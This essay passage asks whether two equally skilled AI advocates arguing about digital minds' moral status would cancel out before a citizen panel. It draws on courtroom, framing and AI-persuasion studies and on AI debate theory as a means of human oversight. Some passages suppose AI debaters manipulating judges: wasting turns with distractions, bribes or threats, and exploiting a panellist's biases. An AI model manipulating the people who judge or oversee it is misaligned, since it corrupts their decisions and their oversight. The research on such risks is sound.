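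Choosing two advocates with similar credentials would not ensure that they were equally skilled. In Las Vegas, defenders with ten years in the office got their clients 17% less time than first-year defenders did, but the law school they had attended made no detectable difference. Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, studied 180 private lawyers whom a Texas county appointed to minor criminal cases in rotation. The better lawyers there tended to be less experienced and to come from lower-ranked law schools. Moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised the chance that the court would dismiss a case by 6 percentage points. A fair contest would require matching lawyers on their results in comparable cases, and no such results exist for AI advocates arguing about digital minds.

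Better lawyers in the Texas county helped Black defendants about twice as much as white ones. Mikdash and colleagues trace the difference to cases where the law was more ambiguous. That fits the additive model, in which added influence rarely changes a verdict that the reasons already make nearly certain but often changes a close one. The moral status of digital minds is highly ambiguous, so a modest mismatch between the panel's advocates could matter a lot.

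None of these studies measures rhetorical push alone. A defender who finds an alibi witness gives the court a reason to acquit, which may lead to a better verdict. Many of the differences also arise before anyone addresses a judge. Abrams and Yoon suspect that some defenders negotiate guilty pleas better with prosecutors, and Mikdash and colleagues also point to work done before trial. None of the studies matched defence lawyers with equally able prosecutors. They do show that individual skill affects outcomes a lot and is hard to spot, so equal pushes in real contests are less likely than the New Jersey averages suggest. Across 421 cases with two lawyers, the sides can come out even on average although many of the individual cases were mismatched.

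### Opposing frames in politics

Political campaigns often fight over which consideration voters should have in mind. Political scientists call this framing. A campaign against a new housing estate may talk about lost countryside, while its opponents talk about rents, and neither has to say anything false.

In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected that earlier experiments had usually shown people a single frame, whereas voters in a democracy hear several. One of their survey experiments asked Americans whether they would allow a hate group to hold a rally. 85% said yes when the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it began with the risk of violence. In the additive model, two equally strong phrases would each need a push of about 0.6 to produce that gap. That is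 three times the push that Liu and colleagues measured for a manipulative device in an AI debate, perhaps because survey respondents answer on the spot with little other information.

Other respondents heard both frames, and they tended to choose the side that fitted their general political principles rather than answer at random. A similar experiment tested opinions on government spending for the poor, with one frame about helping people get ahead and another about higher taxes, and found the same kind of result.

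Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, varied both the strength and the direction of frames. They asked students and other adults about a plan to manage urban growth and, in a second experiment, about an extremist group's rally. For urban growth, the strong frames were the protection of open space and the cost to the economy, and the weak ones were a sense of community and doubts about voters' competence to decide. Opposing strong frames largely offset each other, leaving opinions near those of a control group that had heard neither. A strong frame beat a weak one even when people heard the weak one more often, and a weak frame sometimes backfired, pushing people further towards the strong one. Both experiments presented the competing frames in one sitting. Later experiments that spread them over time are covered with the evidence on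 speaking order.

These results can be read as evidence that opposing advocates cancel out or that prior leanings decide the outcome, and both readings can be true. Suppose half of voters lean 1 unit towards allowing the rally, half lean 1 unit against it, and each frame pushes voters 1 unit towards its side.

| Frames that voters hear | Support among those leaning for | Support among those leaning against | Average support |
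|---|---|---|---|
| For the rally only | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| Against the rally only | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| Both | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| Neither | 84% | 16% | 50% |

When voters hear both frames, average support returns to 50%, as it would if the frames cancelled out. But the gap in support between the two groups grows from 48 points with one frame to 68 with both, so voters' prior leanings predict their answers better. A campaigner who looked only at the average would miss this change and conclude that the frames had no effect.

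The example also shows why closer agreement between values and votes doesn't prove that competition strengthens values. Nobody's leaning changed in it; the unopposed frame had obscured the leanings, and the opposing frame made them visible again. Chong and Druckman's control group heard neither frame, so it provides the baseline needed to test for amplification. Average opinion moved only slightly from that baseline, which is evidence against a large effect in one direction, but that alone doesn't rule out that the two camps moved apart by equal amounts.

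Whether falling back on prior values is a failure depends on the values. A voter who allows the rally because she has long believed in free speech is acting on a reason, while one who allows it because he likes how the group dresses is merely biased. In the framing experiments, both would count as following their leanings. It is usually easy to say which leanings are errors on a factual question, but the citizen panel has to decide partly on the basis of its own views about who deserves moral concern. If a panellist rejects digital minds because she believes that only living things can suffer, A's defenders will call it prejudice, and B's will say that she relied on what she already believed.

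The experiments count against both the fear that voters who hear two effective messages give up and pick at random and the hope that the better reasons simply win. Chong and Druckman's strong frames were the ones people found persuasive, which need not be true or even very relevant. A strong frame that defeats a weak one may therefore have offered better reasons or just a better slogan.

### AI persuaders who meet no opposition

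No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured the net change in opinion when the same person hears two opposing AI persuaders on a political issue. Almost all studies of AI persuasion are one-sided. For example, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, gave each AI a single stance to argue, so its large sample provides no direct evidence about competition.

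*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) came a little closer to testing opposing advocates, in two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In the first, chatbots arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower in-state college fees raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a human campaign video. In the second, chatbots argued both sides of that issue and of a minimum wage dispute, but each participant talked only to a chatbot that disagreed with them.

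These one-sided figures give some idea of how closely matched today's systems are. On immigration, the most persuasive model, Claude Sonnet 4, moved support by 22.4 points and the least persuasive, Grok 4, by 18.8. The gap is much smaller than either effect, so if opposing effects simply add up, pitting the two models against each other should cancel most of the movement. But instructions also matter. Telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information cut its average effect across the two issues from 17.1 points to 12.7, while the same instruction made little difference to Claude. Two copies of the same model could therefore be badly matched if they were given different instructions.

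The format of the contest may also reduce both advocates' influence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A judge who only reads a debate gets something closer to the written message. If the citizen panel could listen to A and B but not talk with them, both advocates would be less persuasive, and the contest would be safer even if their influence did not cancel exactly.

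Two-sided experiments do exist for questions with known answers. The nearest to politics is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. When a single AI argued against a judge's existing belief, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%, and among judges with mainstream views it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. Judges who heard two opposing AIs were more accurate than those who heard one, and fewer of them abandoned a correct belief. The benefit was greatest for people with mainstream views. Carro and colleagues found a similar advantage for debate on less politicised scientific topics. Both results suggest that an opponent protects people from being talked out of correct beliefs, at least when the AIs are only as persuasive as today's.

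An experiment on political opinion would need the same four groups as the arbitration table: people who hear an AI for the policy, an AI against it, both, or neither. Researchers would also have to record each participant's values at the start and measure their opinion before and after, because comparing the average opinions of the last two groups would miss changes that offset each other. If two AIs turned every supporter into an opponent and an equal number of opponents into supporters, the average would not change.

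## When competition lets the better reasons decide

Equal persuasive power does not favour the better case, so some other feature of the contest must. Economists have pointed to facts that nobody can forge, and to evidence that is easier to find when it supports the truth. Computer scientists have shown how a judge who can't follow a whole argument may still settle it by checking one step. Moral questions only partly meet the conditions these mechanisms require.

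### Facts that one side would rather hide

An advocate who cannot lie can still mislead by leaving things out. A seller, for example, can prove that a product meets one safety standard without mentioning a stricter one that it fails. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties brings out these omitted facts. In their model, the parties can withhold information, but anything they supply must be verifiable.

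Suppose researchers ran four tests on a digital mind, and a panellist who saw every result would add them up correctly. Positive numbers favour Advocate A.

| Test result | Effect on the panellist |
|---|---|
| It avoids damage even when this costs it a reward | +3 |
| It reports distress without prompting | +1 |
| Its reports of distress stop after a trivial rewording | −4 |
| It has no internal process resembling a pain signal | −2 |
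| All four results | −2 |

If the panellist takes what she hears at face value, she ends at +4 when only A speaks and at −6 when only B speaks. When both speak, she hears all four results and ends at −2, exactly where full information would put her. She gets there without needing to suspect either advocate, even though neither tried to be fair.

The reasoning doesn't depend on these numbers, as long as the advocates want opposite verdicts. If the panellist settles on an opinion different from the one they would hold with full information, it is too favourable to one side, and the other side gains by revealing everything that remains hidden.

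A more sceptical panellist might manage with one advocate. If she knew the researchers had run four tests, and A showed her only two, she could assume the others went badly for A. But she would have to know which results to ask for. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed, and that it is not generally enough when she isn't. Sufficiently opposed interests let an unsophisticated judge reach the right decision, according to the summary of their result in Botelho (2001), *Strategic behavior at trial*.

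This holds even if A and B are not equally eloquent, as long as B knows the unfavourable results and has a chance to present them. A superhuman advocate should be good at finding such results. The panellist must also understand each result and give it the right weight. If A could talk her into counting the −4 as −1, she would end at +1 even after seeing every result.

The advocates may not need to prove every claim. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) finds that when speakers can prove only some of what they say, a decision maker can still draw correct conclusions from surprisingly little proof if she knows that the speakers want different things. But in *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023), where two perfectly informed rivals can misreport the facts and face a penalty that grows with the size of the lie, only part of the information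 reaches the decision maker. An AI advocate might face no penalty for a false claim except the risk of exposure, so the panel would need a quick way to verify what it hears.

### Litigants who offset a jury's bias

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, went further by giving the jury a bias. Their model, which Botelho describes in more detail, treats evidence as flips of an uneven coin.

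1. The coin lands heads with probability p, which stands for the defendant's true liability. Both litigants know p, but the jury doesn't.
2. Each litigant pays for every flip it makes. The plaintiff shows the jury only heads, and the defendant shows only tails.
3. The jury naively treats the flips it sees as a fair sample. Its bias works like a stock of imaginary earlier flips, which it adds to the real ones.
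4. The jury's estimate of p is the share of heads in the combined total.

Froeb and Kobayashi found that the jury reaches the correct estimate anyway, provided both litigants choose to produce evidence. A simplified calculation, in which the coin lands exactly at its average rate, shows why. Suppose p is 60%, the amount at stake is worth 1,000 flips, and the jury starts with 10 imaginary heads and 50 imaginary tails, so it initially puts liability at 17%.

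Write H and T for the total heads and tails, including the imaginary ones, and S for their sum. One more head raises the jury's estimate by about T/S², and the plaintiff gets a head from 60% of flips. Each side keeps flipping until another flip would gain it no more than the flip costs:

plaintiff: 0.6 × 1,000 × T/S² = 1

defendant: 0.4 × 1,000 × H/S² = 1

Together these give 0.6T = 0.4H, so heads make up 60% of the total, which is the true share. The total is 240, with 144 heads and 96 tails. Without the imaginary flips, the plaintiff shows 134 heads, which takes about 223 flips, and the defendant shows 46 tails, which takes 115.

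The jury's bias disappears in this model mainly for two reasons. Evidence for the true answer takes less effort to find, because a coin that favours heads produces them more often. And the side that the jury dislikes responds by working almost twice as hard. A rule that held the litigants to equal efforts would therefore bring the bias back. If each side could make only 100 flips, the jury would see 60 heads and 40 tails, add its imaginary flips and settle on 44%. With 1,000 flips each, it would reach 58%. Debate protocols usually give both sides the same number of turns, which is fair to the advocates but prevents the disfavoured one from making up the difference.

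The mechanism also fails if the bias is strong enough. If the jury starts with 10 imaginary heads and 150 imaginary tails, the defendant does best by presenting nothing. The plaintiff then stops after showing 140 heads, which brings the jury to 50%. Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, point out that litigants also decide whether to go to court, and that strong jury bias worsens the quality of the cases filed.

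The form of the bias matters even more. Enough evidence can outweigh the bias of Froeb and Kobayashi's jury. By Botelho's account, Farmer and Pecorino also considered a jury that multiplies the evidence by a biased factor, much like the discounting court in Skaperdas and Vaidya's formula. If this jury counts each head as half a head, the litigants in the example still produce heads and tails in a ratio of 3 to 2, but the jury reads it as 1.5 to 2, or 43% heads. Farmer and Pecorino concluded that competition can sometimes make the initial bias worse. A panellist who has never thought about digital minds may resemble Froeb and Kobayashi's jury, in which case more good arguments will help her. One who discounts every argument in favour of a machine resembles Farmer and Pecorino's.

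Even an impartial court can produce lopsided results. *On the Economics of Trials* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1998) models two litigants who search the same pool of credible evidence and present the best they find to a court that treats their submissions alike. Outcomes still lean towards the side that can search more cheaply or has more at stake. Suppose a trial decides liability first and then damages, the expected award is 100, and the damages stage costs each side 20. At the liability stage, the defendant stands to lose 120 but the plaintiff stands to gain only 80, so the defendant searches harder.

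The pool of evidence can also be lopsided. Imagine that nine competent experts put the chance that a digital mind can suffer at 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 15, 15 and 60%. Their average is 15%. If A calls the expert who said 60%, B calls one who said 5%, and the panel splits the difference, it arrives at 32.5%, even if everyone has been honest. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) found this bias in a model where each side constructs its own interpretation of the evidence. The bias favoured the less likely, more extreme interpretation, and it faded as the court got better at comparing the two or as the evidence grew.

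B could repair the damage by calling the other experts, if the panel had time to hear them. If it didn't, a neutral investigator who reported the average might do better than two advocates. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compared these arrangements and found that neither was always better, because advocates know more but an idealised investigator is neutral.

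### Checking one step of a long argument

Disclosure fails when the relevant facts are too many or too technical for the judge. Debate is meant to work even then, because an opponent can direct the judge to the one place where an argument goes wrong. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. If it does, they hope the best strategy for both debaters will be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

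They picture the full case for an answer as a tree, with the answer as the trunk, the arguments for and against it as branches, and the replies to those arguments as smaller branches. The tree is far too big for the judge to inspect, but a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters always choose their strongest move, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two Go masters is evidence about which opening move was better.

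One example is counting prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. The six primes up to 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. Under the rules, she must say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob then challenges the half where her count is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob challenges |
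|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

Alice now has to claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. At each step Alice could have put the extra prime in the other half, but she could not remove it, because her two counts had to add up to the previous one. If she had told the truth from the start, Bob could have challenged any half and found nothing wrong.

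Doubling the range adds only one step. For the primes up to about a billion, the judge would do some thirty additions and check one number, without learning how to count primes efficiently. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical case, in which one AI system writes a large piece of software and another criticises it. The dispute narrows from the whole program to one function, then to a library the function uses, and finally to which version of that library the company runs. A person can look that up without understanding the program.

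Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, shows precisely how much a weak judge gains from advice. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one adviser gives it a proposed solution to check, it can answer those in the class NP, which includes puzzles such as large sudokus that are hard to solve but easy to check.

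With two debaters, the judge can test whether Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply from Bob. With more exchanges, the judge can test whether Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob says, she has a good answer to it, and so on. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfectly played debates can settle every question in PSPACE. That class contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponentially long. One example is working out perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

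The idea is older than AI debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace it to 1981 work on computation by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer. In *Making games short* (1997), Feige and Kilian proved stronger results for refereed games, in which an efficient judge hears two rivals with unlimited computing power. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum later applied a similar model to people who send computations to servers they don't trust.

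Equal rhetorical power plays no part in these results. Alice could be far more charming than Bob and still fail to show that 15 is prime. The rules help because they narrow the dispute to a step where the reasons are overwhelming to anyone who looks. Bob must match Alice's ability to find the false branch, and he needs the right to make her defend it. The theorem also assumes that the judge is a program, which cannot be flattered or frightened. With a human judge, the result is useful only if the last step is so plain that a superhuman persuader couldn't talk the judge out of it. Irving and colleagues describe the link to complexity theory as an analogy.

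### Debates that an honest side can lose

Real debates have fixed lengths, and judges run out of patience. Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied debates with such limits in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. In their model, the world is a long list of features, and a debater reveals the value of one feature each turn. Neither debater can lie, because the judge could check the claim. The judge begins with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly on what it sees, but ignores that the debaters chose what to reveal.

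If each debater has N turns and the answer depends on no more than N features, the truth wins because, as in the disclosure argument, either debater can reveal everything that matters. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the worst-case error is as large as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that are difficult for debate.

Some questions are unfair because one side needs a longer argument. Suppose a system can suffer only if it has ten particular properties, it has all ten, and the judge initially gives each an independent 50% chance. If advocate A, who argues that the system can suffer, has time to demonstrate only five, the judge puts the chance that the other five are also present at 1 in 32, or about 3%. Advocate B can then win by talking about something irrelevant, even though the judge is unbiased and has reasoned correctly about everything it saw.

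Other debates are unstable. If the answer depends on whether the number of features with some property is odd or even, each newly revealed feature can reverse the apparent answer. The judge may then keep switching sides, confident each time, until time runs out.

A debater can also waste the opponent's time with distractions. B might raise an alarming but unlikely objection that A can answer fully, but only over several turns. Once A has used those turns, the judge may have to rely on its first impression of the main question.

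Kovařík and Carey also found that debate works better when each argument is a separate piece of evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. The strengths of the arguments then add up, if they are measured on a suitable scale, and each debater uses its strongest arguments first. Suppose A has arguments worth 3, 1, 1 and 1, and B has four worth 2 each. Taken together, the arguments favour B by 2.

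| Arguments heard from each side | A's total | B's total | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 for A |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | Even |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | +1 for B |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | +2 for B |

A short debate therefore favors the side with one striking argument. The error equals the difference between what the two sides have left unsaid, so a debate can stop early with little error if the remaining arguments are weak or evenly matched. Kovařík and Carey prove that the error after 16 rounds is at most a sixteenth of its maximum possible size in a setting where each feature can matter at most half as much as the one before and each turn reveals one more binary digit of a feature.

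The judge's starting opinion is another term in that sum. Kovařík and Carey assume that it is accurate, and leave biased judges and manipulation to future work. They note that a bribe or threat could work even if the debater couldn't carry it out, as long as the judge believed it.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The prime-counting debate worked because Bob could tell which half of Alice's count was wrong. Sometimes a debater can't tell which part of an opponent's argument is wrong. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had arisen unplanned in experiments.

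Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters know from a quick method, the Miller–Rabin test, that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known efficient method for ordinary computers can find them. Alice nevertheless claims that the number is prime. She splits the smaller numbers into ten ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one assertion is false but not which one. If he guesses, he will probably challenge a true assertion and lose.

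Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. She only has to break an easy question into pieces that are hard for everybody, so matching the debaters' abilities doesn't help. An earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the full argument in a form a human could judge. That gives up debate's main attraction, which is that nobody has to produce or read the whole argument.

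The prover-estimator protocol changes Bob's task instead. He no longer has to locate the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, says whether the original claim is true, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
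4. They break down that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach a question that a human can answer.
5. In each round Alice gains if she has correctly identified the direction of Bob's error, in proportion to its size. Before the last round, the protocol looks for errors by comparing Bob's new estimates with his previous one.

Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob says that each has a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she breaks that subclaim down the same way, he is off by about 1 point. Alice gains very little, and Bob's initial low estimate for her main claim stands.

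But an honest Alice faces a difficulty if her argument is a chain of ten sound steps. Bob can again claim that exactly one step is wrong, with a 10% chance for each. He then rejects her conclusion completely while being only slightly wrong about any one step. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if an error of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε.

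For the ten-step chain, ρ is 10, because a 10% doubt about each step can overturn the conclusion with certainty. Now suppose 400 out of 600 studies find a drug effective, and the question is what most studies show. Errors would have to reverse 100 of the 400 to remove the majority, so each of the 400 would need a 25% chance of being wrong, and ρ is 4. Arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence are more stable than ones that fail if any single step fails.

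The protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without it, the estimator can still defeat false arguments but may also defeat true ones, because the protocol cannot distinguish a sound but fragile argument from an obfuscated one. This matters for the panel because philosophical arguments often depend on several steps all being true. A might argue that suffering depends on how a system processes information, that digital minds process it in the right way, that suffering matters whatever a being is made of, and that equal suffering deserves equal weight. Modest doubts about each step could together defeat the argument. The panel would then have to remember that failing to prove digital minds have moral status does not prove they lack it.

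The mathematical guarantee covers only debaters' average rewards over many questions. It doesn't promise the right verdict in every debate, so it is more reassuring for training than for a panel that votes once. Bob may also need more computing power than Alice, and the proven bound on how much he needs grows more than eightfold with each subclaim added to a round. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

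### What a weak judge gains from a critic

Recent experiments with AI judges show how much a checkable objection helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal gave a strong model 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. The model proposed an answer and argued for it. A second copy of the model then acted as critic and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with a form of consultancy that had no critic.

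The researchers measured the judge with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approved every answer would score badly even if most answers were right. The researchers also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had done some checking of its own.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
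|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points. Repeating the first pairing's test with a simpler prompt improved the judge's performance in consultancy and cut debate's lead to 7.3 points, the low end of that range. The small differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

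In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge could trace what the program does with it. These judges approved bad answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more good ones. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the arguments instead of testing them.

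The researchers think both conditions are necessary, but five pairings can't establish this. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the results don't show what would happen if a judge ignored a good critic or carefully checked a poor one. The successful pairings also used the most capable models.

Rebuttals added nothing measurable in the successful pairings, where judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94 to 99% of the time. This supports the idea that an objection helps if the judge can check it. It is no evidence for the theorists' further hope that many rounds of argument can let a weak judge decide much harder questions. The later rounds may have added nothing because these judges could test the first objection directly.

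The critic in these experiments could also agree with the proposer, so its decision to object was informative. Advocate B has to object whether or not A is right, so the panel learns nothing from B's disagreement alone and must rely entirely on the content of the objections. The study used tasks with definite answers and leaves open whether the benefit extends to less clear-cut ones.

### What a moral dispute offers to check

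A debate about digital minds contains many claims that the panel could check. Kovařík and Carey suggest that real debaters will make broad claims that commit them to more specific ones. A debater then loses if it contradicts its answer or an earlier commitment, or if it makes a specific claim that the judge can test and find false. In their example, two debaters argue over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can look at only one pixel. One debater says a brown patch is the dog's ear, the other says it is the collar of a white cat, and they continue until a claim about a single pixel settles the dispute.

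Moral arguments have factual premises that the panel can test in this way. If A says that a system keeps avoiding damage even when that means giving up a reward, B can ask to have the experiment rerun in front of the panel. Disclosure works here too, because each advocate has a motive to present the results that the other leaves out.

Panellists can also check whether an advocate's claims are consistent. B might say early on that only living things can suffer, and later that a dog's pain matters because of how its brain processes signals. A can ask whether a machine that processed signals the same way would matter too. The panellists don't need to know neuroscience to see that B must give up one statement or explain how they fit together.

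Advocates can also draw out the implications of a principle. If equal interests deserve equal weight, a company might be able to outweigh a city's interests by making a million copies of one digital mind. If only biological beings matter, a person would stop mattering at some point as surgeons replaced their neurons with chips one at a time. The panel can check whether these conclusions follow. A superhuman opponent should be very good at finding a principle's most awkward implication, which may be more useful than matching its rival's eloquence.

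Panellists can agree on every fact, and each be consistent, yet disagree about whether an implication is bad enough to abandon the principle. One may accept that a million copies outweigh a city, while another takes that implication as proof that the principle is wrong. The debate has then reached its last step, as it did with the number 15, but a panellist can't check this step the way she could divide 15 by 3. She can only consult her own reaction, which a moving phrase or a long-standing prejudice can influence as much as it could have at the start.

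The theorems do not remove this difficulty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as an oracle, meaning they assume it answers each small question correctly, so their guarantee does not cover systematic human error. Something outside the judge determines the correct answer to a question about software. But when the question is how much a copied mind's pain matters, the theorems guarantee only that a large moral conclusion will follow from the small judgements people make, so the conclusion can be no more reliable than those judgements.

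How much the panel can gain therefore depends on where its members disagree. If nearly all of them would protect any being that can suffer but disagree about whether digital minds can, the dispute is mostly about facts, and two well-informed opponents could help a great deal. If they agree about the facts but disagree about how much a copy should count, checking will rule out confused positions but leave several coherent ones. The government could find out which situation it was in by having the panel vote first on the factual claims and disputed inferences, and then on how much weight digital minds should receive.

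## How a judge's biases can settle a balanced contest

Once two advocates have taken a panellist through every fact and inference about digital minds that she can check, her leanings decide whatever is still in dispute. Some of those leanings are convictions she is entitled to act on, and others are prejudices. The panel has no answer key, so it needs another way to tell them apart.

### Telling a bias from a value

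One way to detect a bias is to change something irrelevant to the question and see whether the verdict changes too. Suppose the panellist sides with B after hearing B's 2,000-word speech, but sides with A when an editor has cut that speech to 500 words without removing an argument. Then the speech's length was influencing her. Wording and speaking order can be tested the same way. This invariance test doesn't require anyone to know the right verdict, since opposite verdicts can't both follow from the same reasons.

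*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) reports that AI judges often reverse their decisions when someone challenges them afterwards, particularly when the challenge invokes authority. They can do this even after expressing high confidence. Their new justification often has little in common with the old one, so the reversal looks more like rationalisation than correcting a mistake.

A steady prejudice passes the invariance test, though, because a judge who would reject digital minds whatever the length, wording or order of the arguments is consistent. To detect her prejudice, the organisers would have to tell her what influenced her and ask whether, on reflection, she stands by it. An influence that she would disown fails this endorsement test and counts as a bias. She would probably disown voting against A because its synthetic voice sounded cold, but stand by voting against A because she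 believes that only living things can suffer.

However, reflection may not lead to a single answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this problem in *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay about the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of that person would value. Carlsmith calls this view idealizing subjectivism and had long treated it as a best guess, but found that it had problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

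Indeterminacy matters most here, because what the panellist concludes after a year of thinking may depend on where she starts. If she starts with the history of how people came to care about animals, she may end up treating the capacity to suffer as all that counts. If she starts with companies that sell lonely people a machine's affection, she may end up trusting her suspicion of machines. Both versions of her would be informed, calm and sincere, but they would disown different influences. She already needs values to choose which version to trust, so the test is partly circular. And if she waits to learn what her ideal self would say, she is putting off a choice that only she can make. Carlsmith concludes, fairly modestly, that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and that they can choose how much authority to give a particular process of reflection.

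The endorsement test still works when the panellist would reach the same conclusion however she reflected. We can safely call the cold voice's influence a bias if she would always disown it, and her concern for suffering is a value if she would always keep it. When her conclusion depends on how she reflects, there may be no settled answer to whether an influence is a bias. This is a problem in a contest between two superhuman persuaders, because each can try to start her reflecting in the way that favours its side.

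*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. One is biased and context-sensitive judgement, and another is plural and contested values. More careful judging could reduce the first but would leave the second unchanged. A panel that splits because its members hold different considered values has still done what the government asked of it.

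The pattern of votes alone can't show whether the judges' biases decided the outcome. *The Judging Game*, an article about courts, points out that people tend to settle clear cases before trial, so judges mostly see close ones. Under the right conditions, the decisions of rational and mostly impartial judges then look exactly like political bias or coin tosses. Governments don't convene panels on easy questions either, so if the fifteen votes on digital minds match how the panellists felt beforehand, that alone doesn't show they were prejudiced.

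### Equal skill against an uneven weakness

If both advocates have read everything the panellist ever wrote online, each can look for whatever will move her. If technical language impresses her, A and B can both use it, so their equal skill should cancel out. But a bias towards one conclusion helps only one advocate. If she has always thought of computers as appliances, B can evoke that whole attitude with one image of a toaster pleading for its life, and A has nothing comparable to use on her.

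The additive model can represent this if each advocate's push is its skill multiplied by the opening that the judge offers. Let s be the skill, the same for both, and let kA and kB be the distance that one unit of skill moves this judge towards A and towards B. Then

P(A) = Φ(r + b + s(kA − kB)).

Suppose the reasons favour A by 1 and the panellist begins with no active bias (b = 0). Suppose also that her attitude to appliances makes B's openings 20% better than A's, so kA = 1 and kB = 1.2.

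| Skill of both advocates | Net push towards B | Chance that she votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 79% |
| 5 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 16% |

The advocates are evenly matched in every row, but as both become more skilled, the better case goes from very likely to win to very unlikely to win. A bias in the judge that is too small to matter when both advocates are amateurs decides the contest when both are experts.

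It is much less clear whether real contests behave like this, because more skilled advocates also bring out more reasons. If each unit of skill on both sides added 0.3 to r, because the advocates found evidence that favoured A, A would win 98% of the time at skill 10. The verdict depends on whether the effect of the reasons or the effect of the judge's bias grows faster with skill, and nobody has measured either rate for advocates of this kind.

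It also isn't obvious that the side the judge already favours has better opportunities to persuade her. People who lean against a position have more room to move towards it, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who started out hostile. A could also tell the panellist that B is exploiting her picture of a toaster. But a lean persists without new arguments, while the advocate working against it has to win each point afresh.

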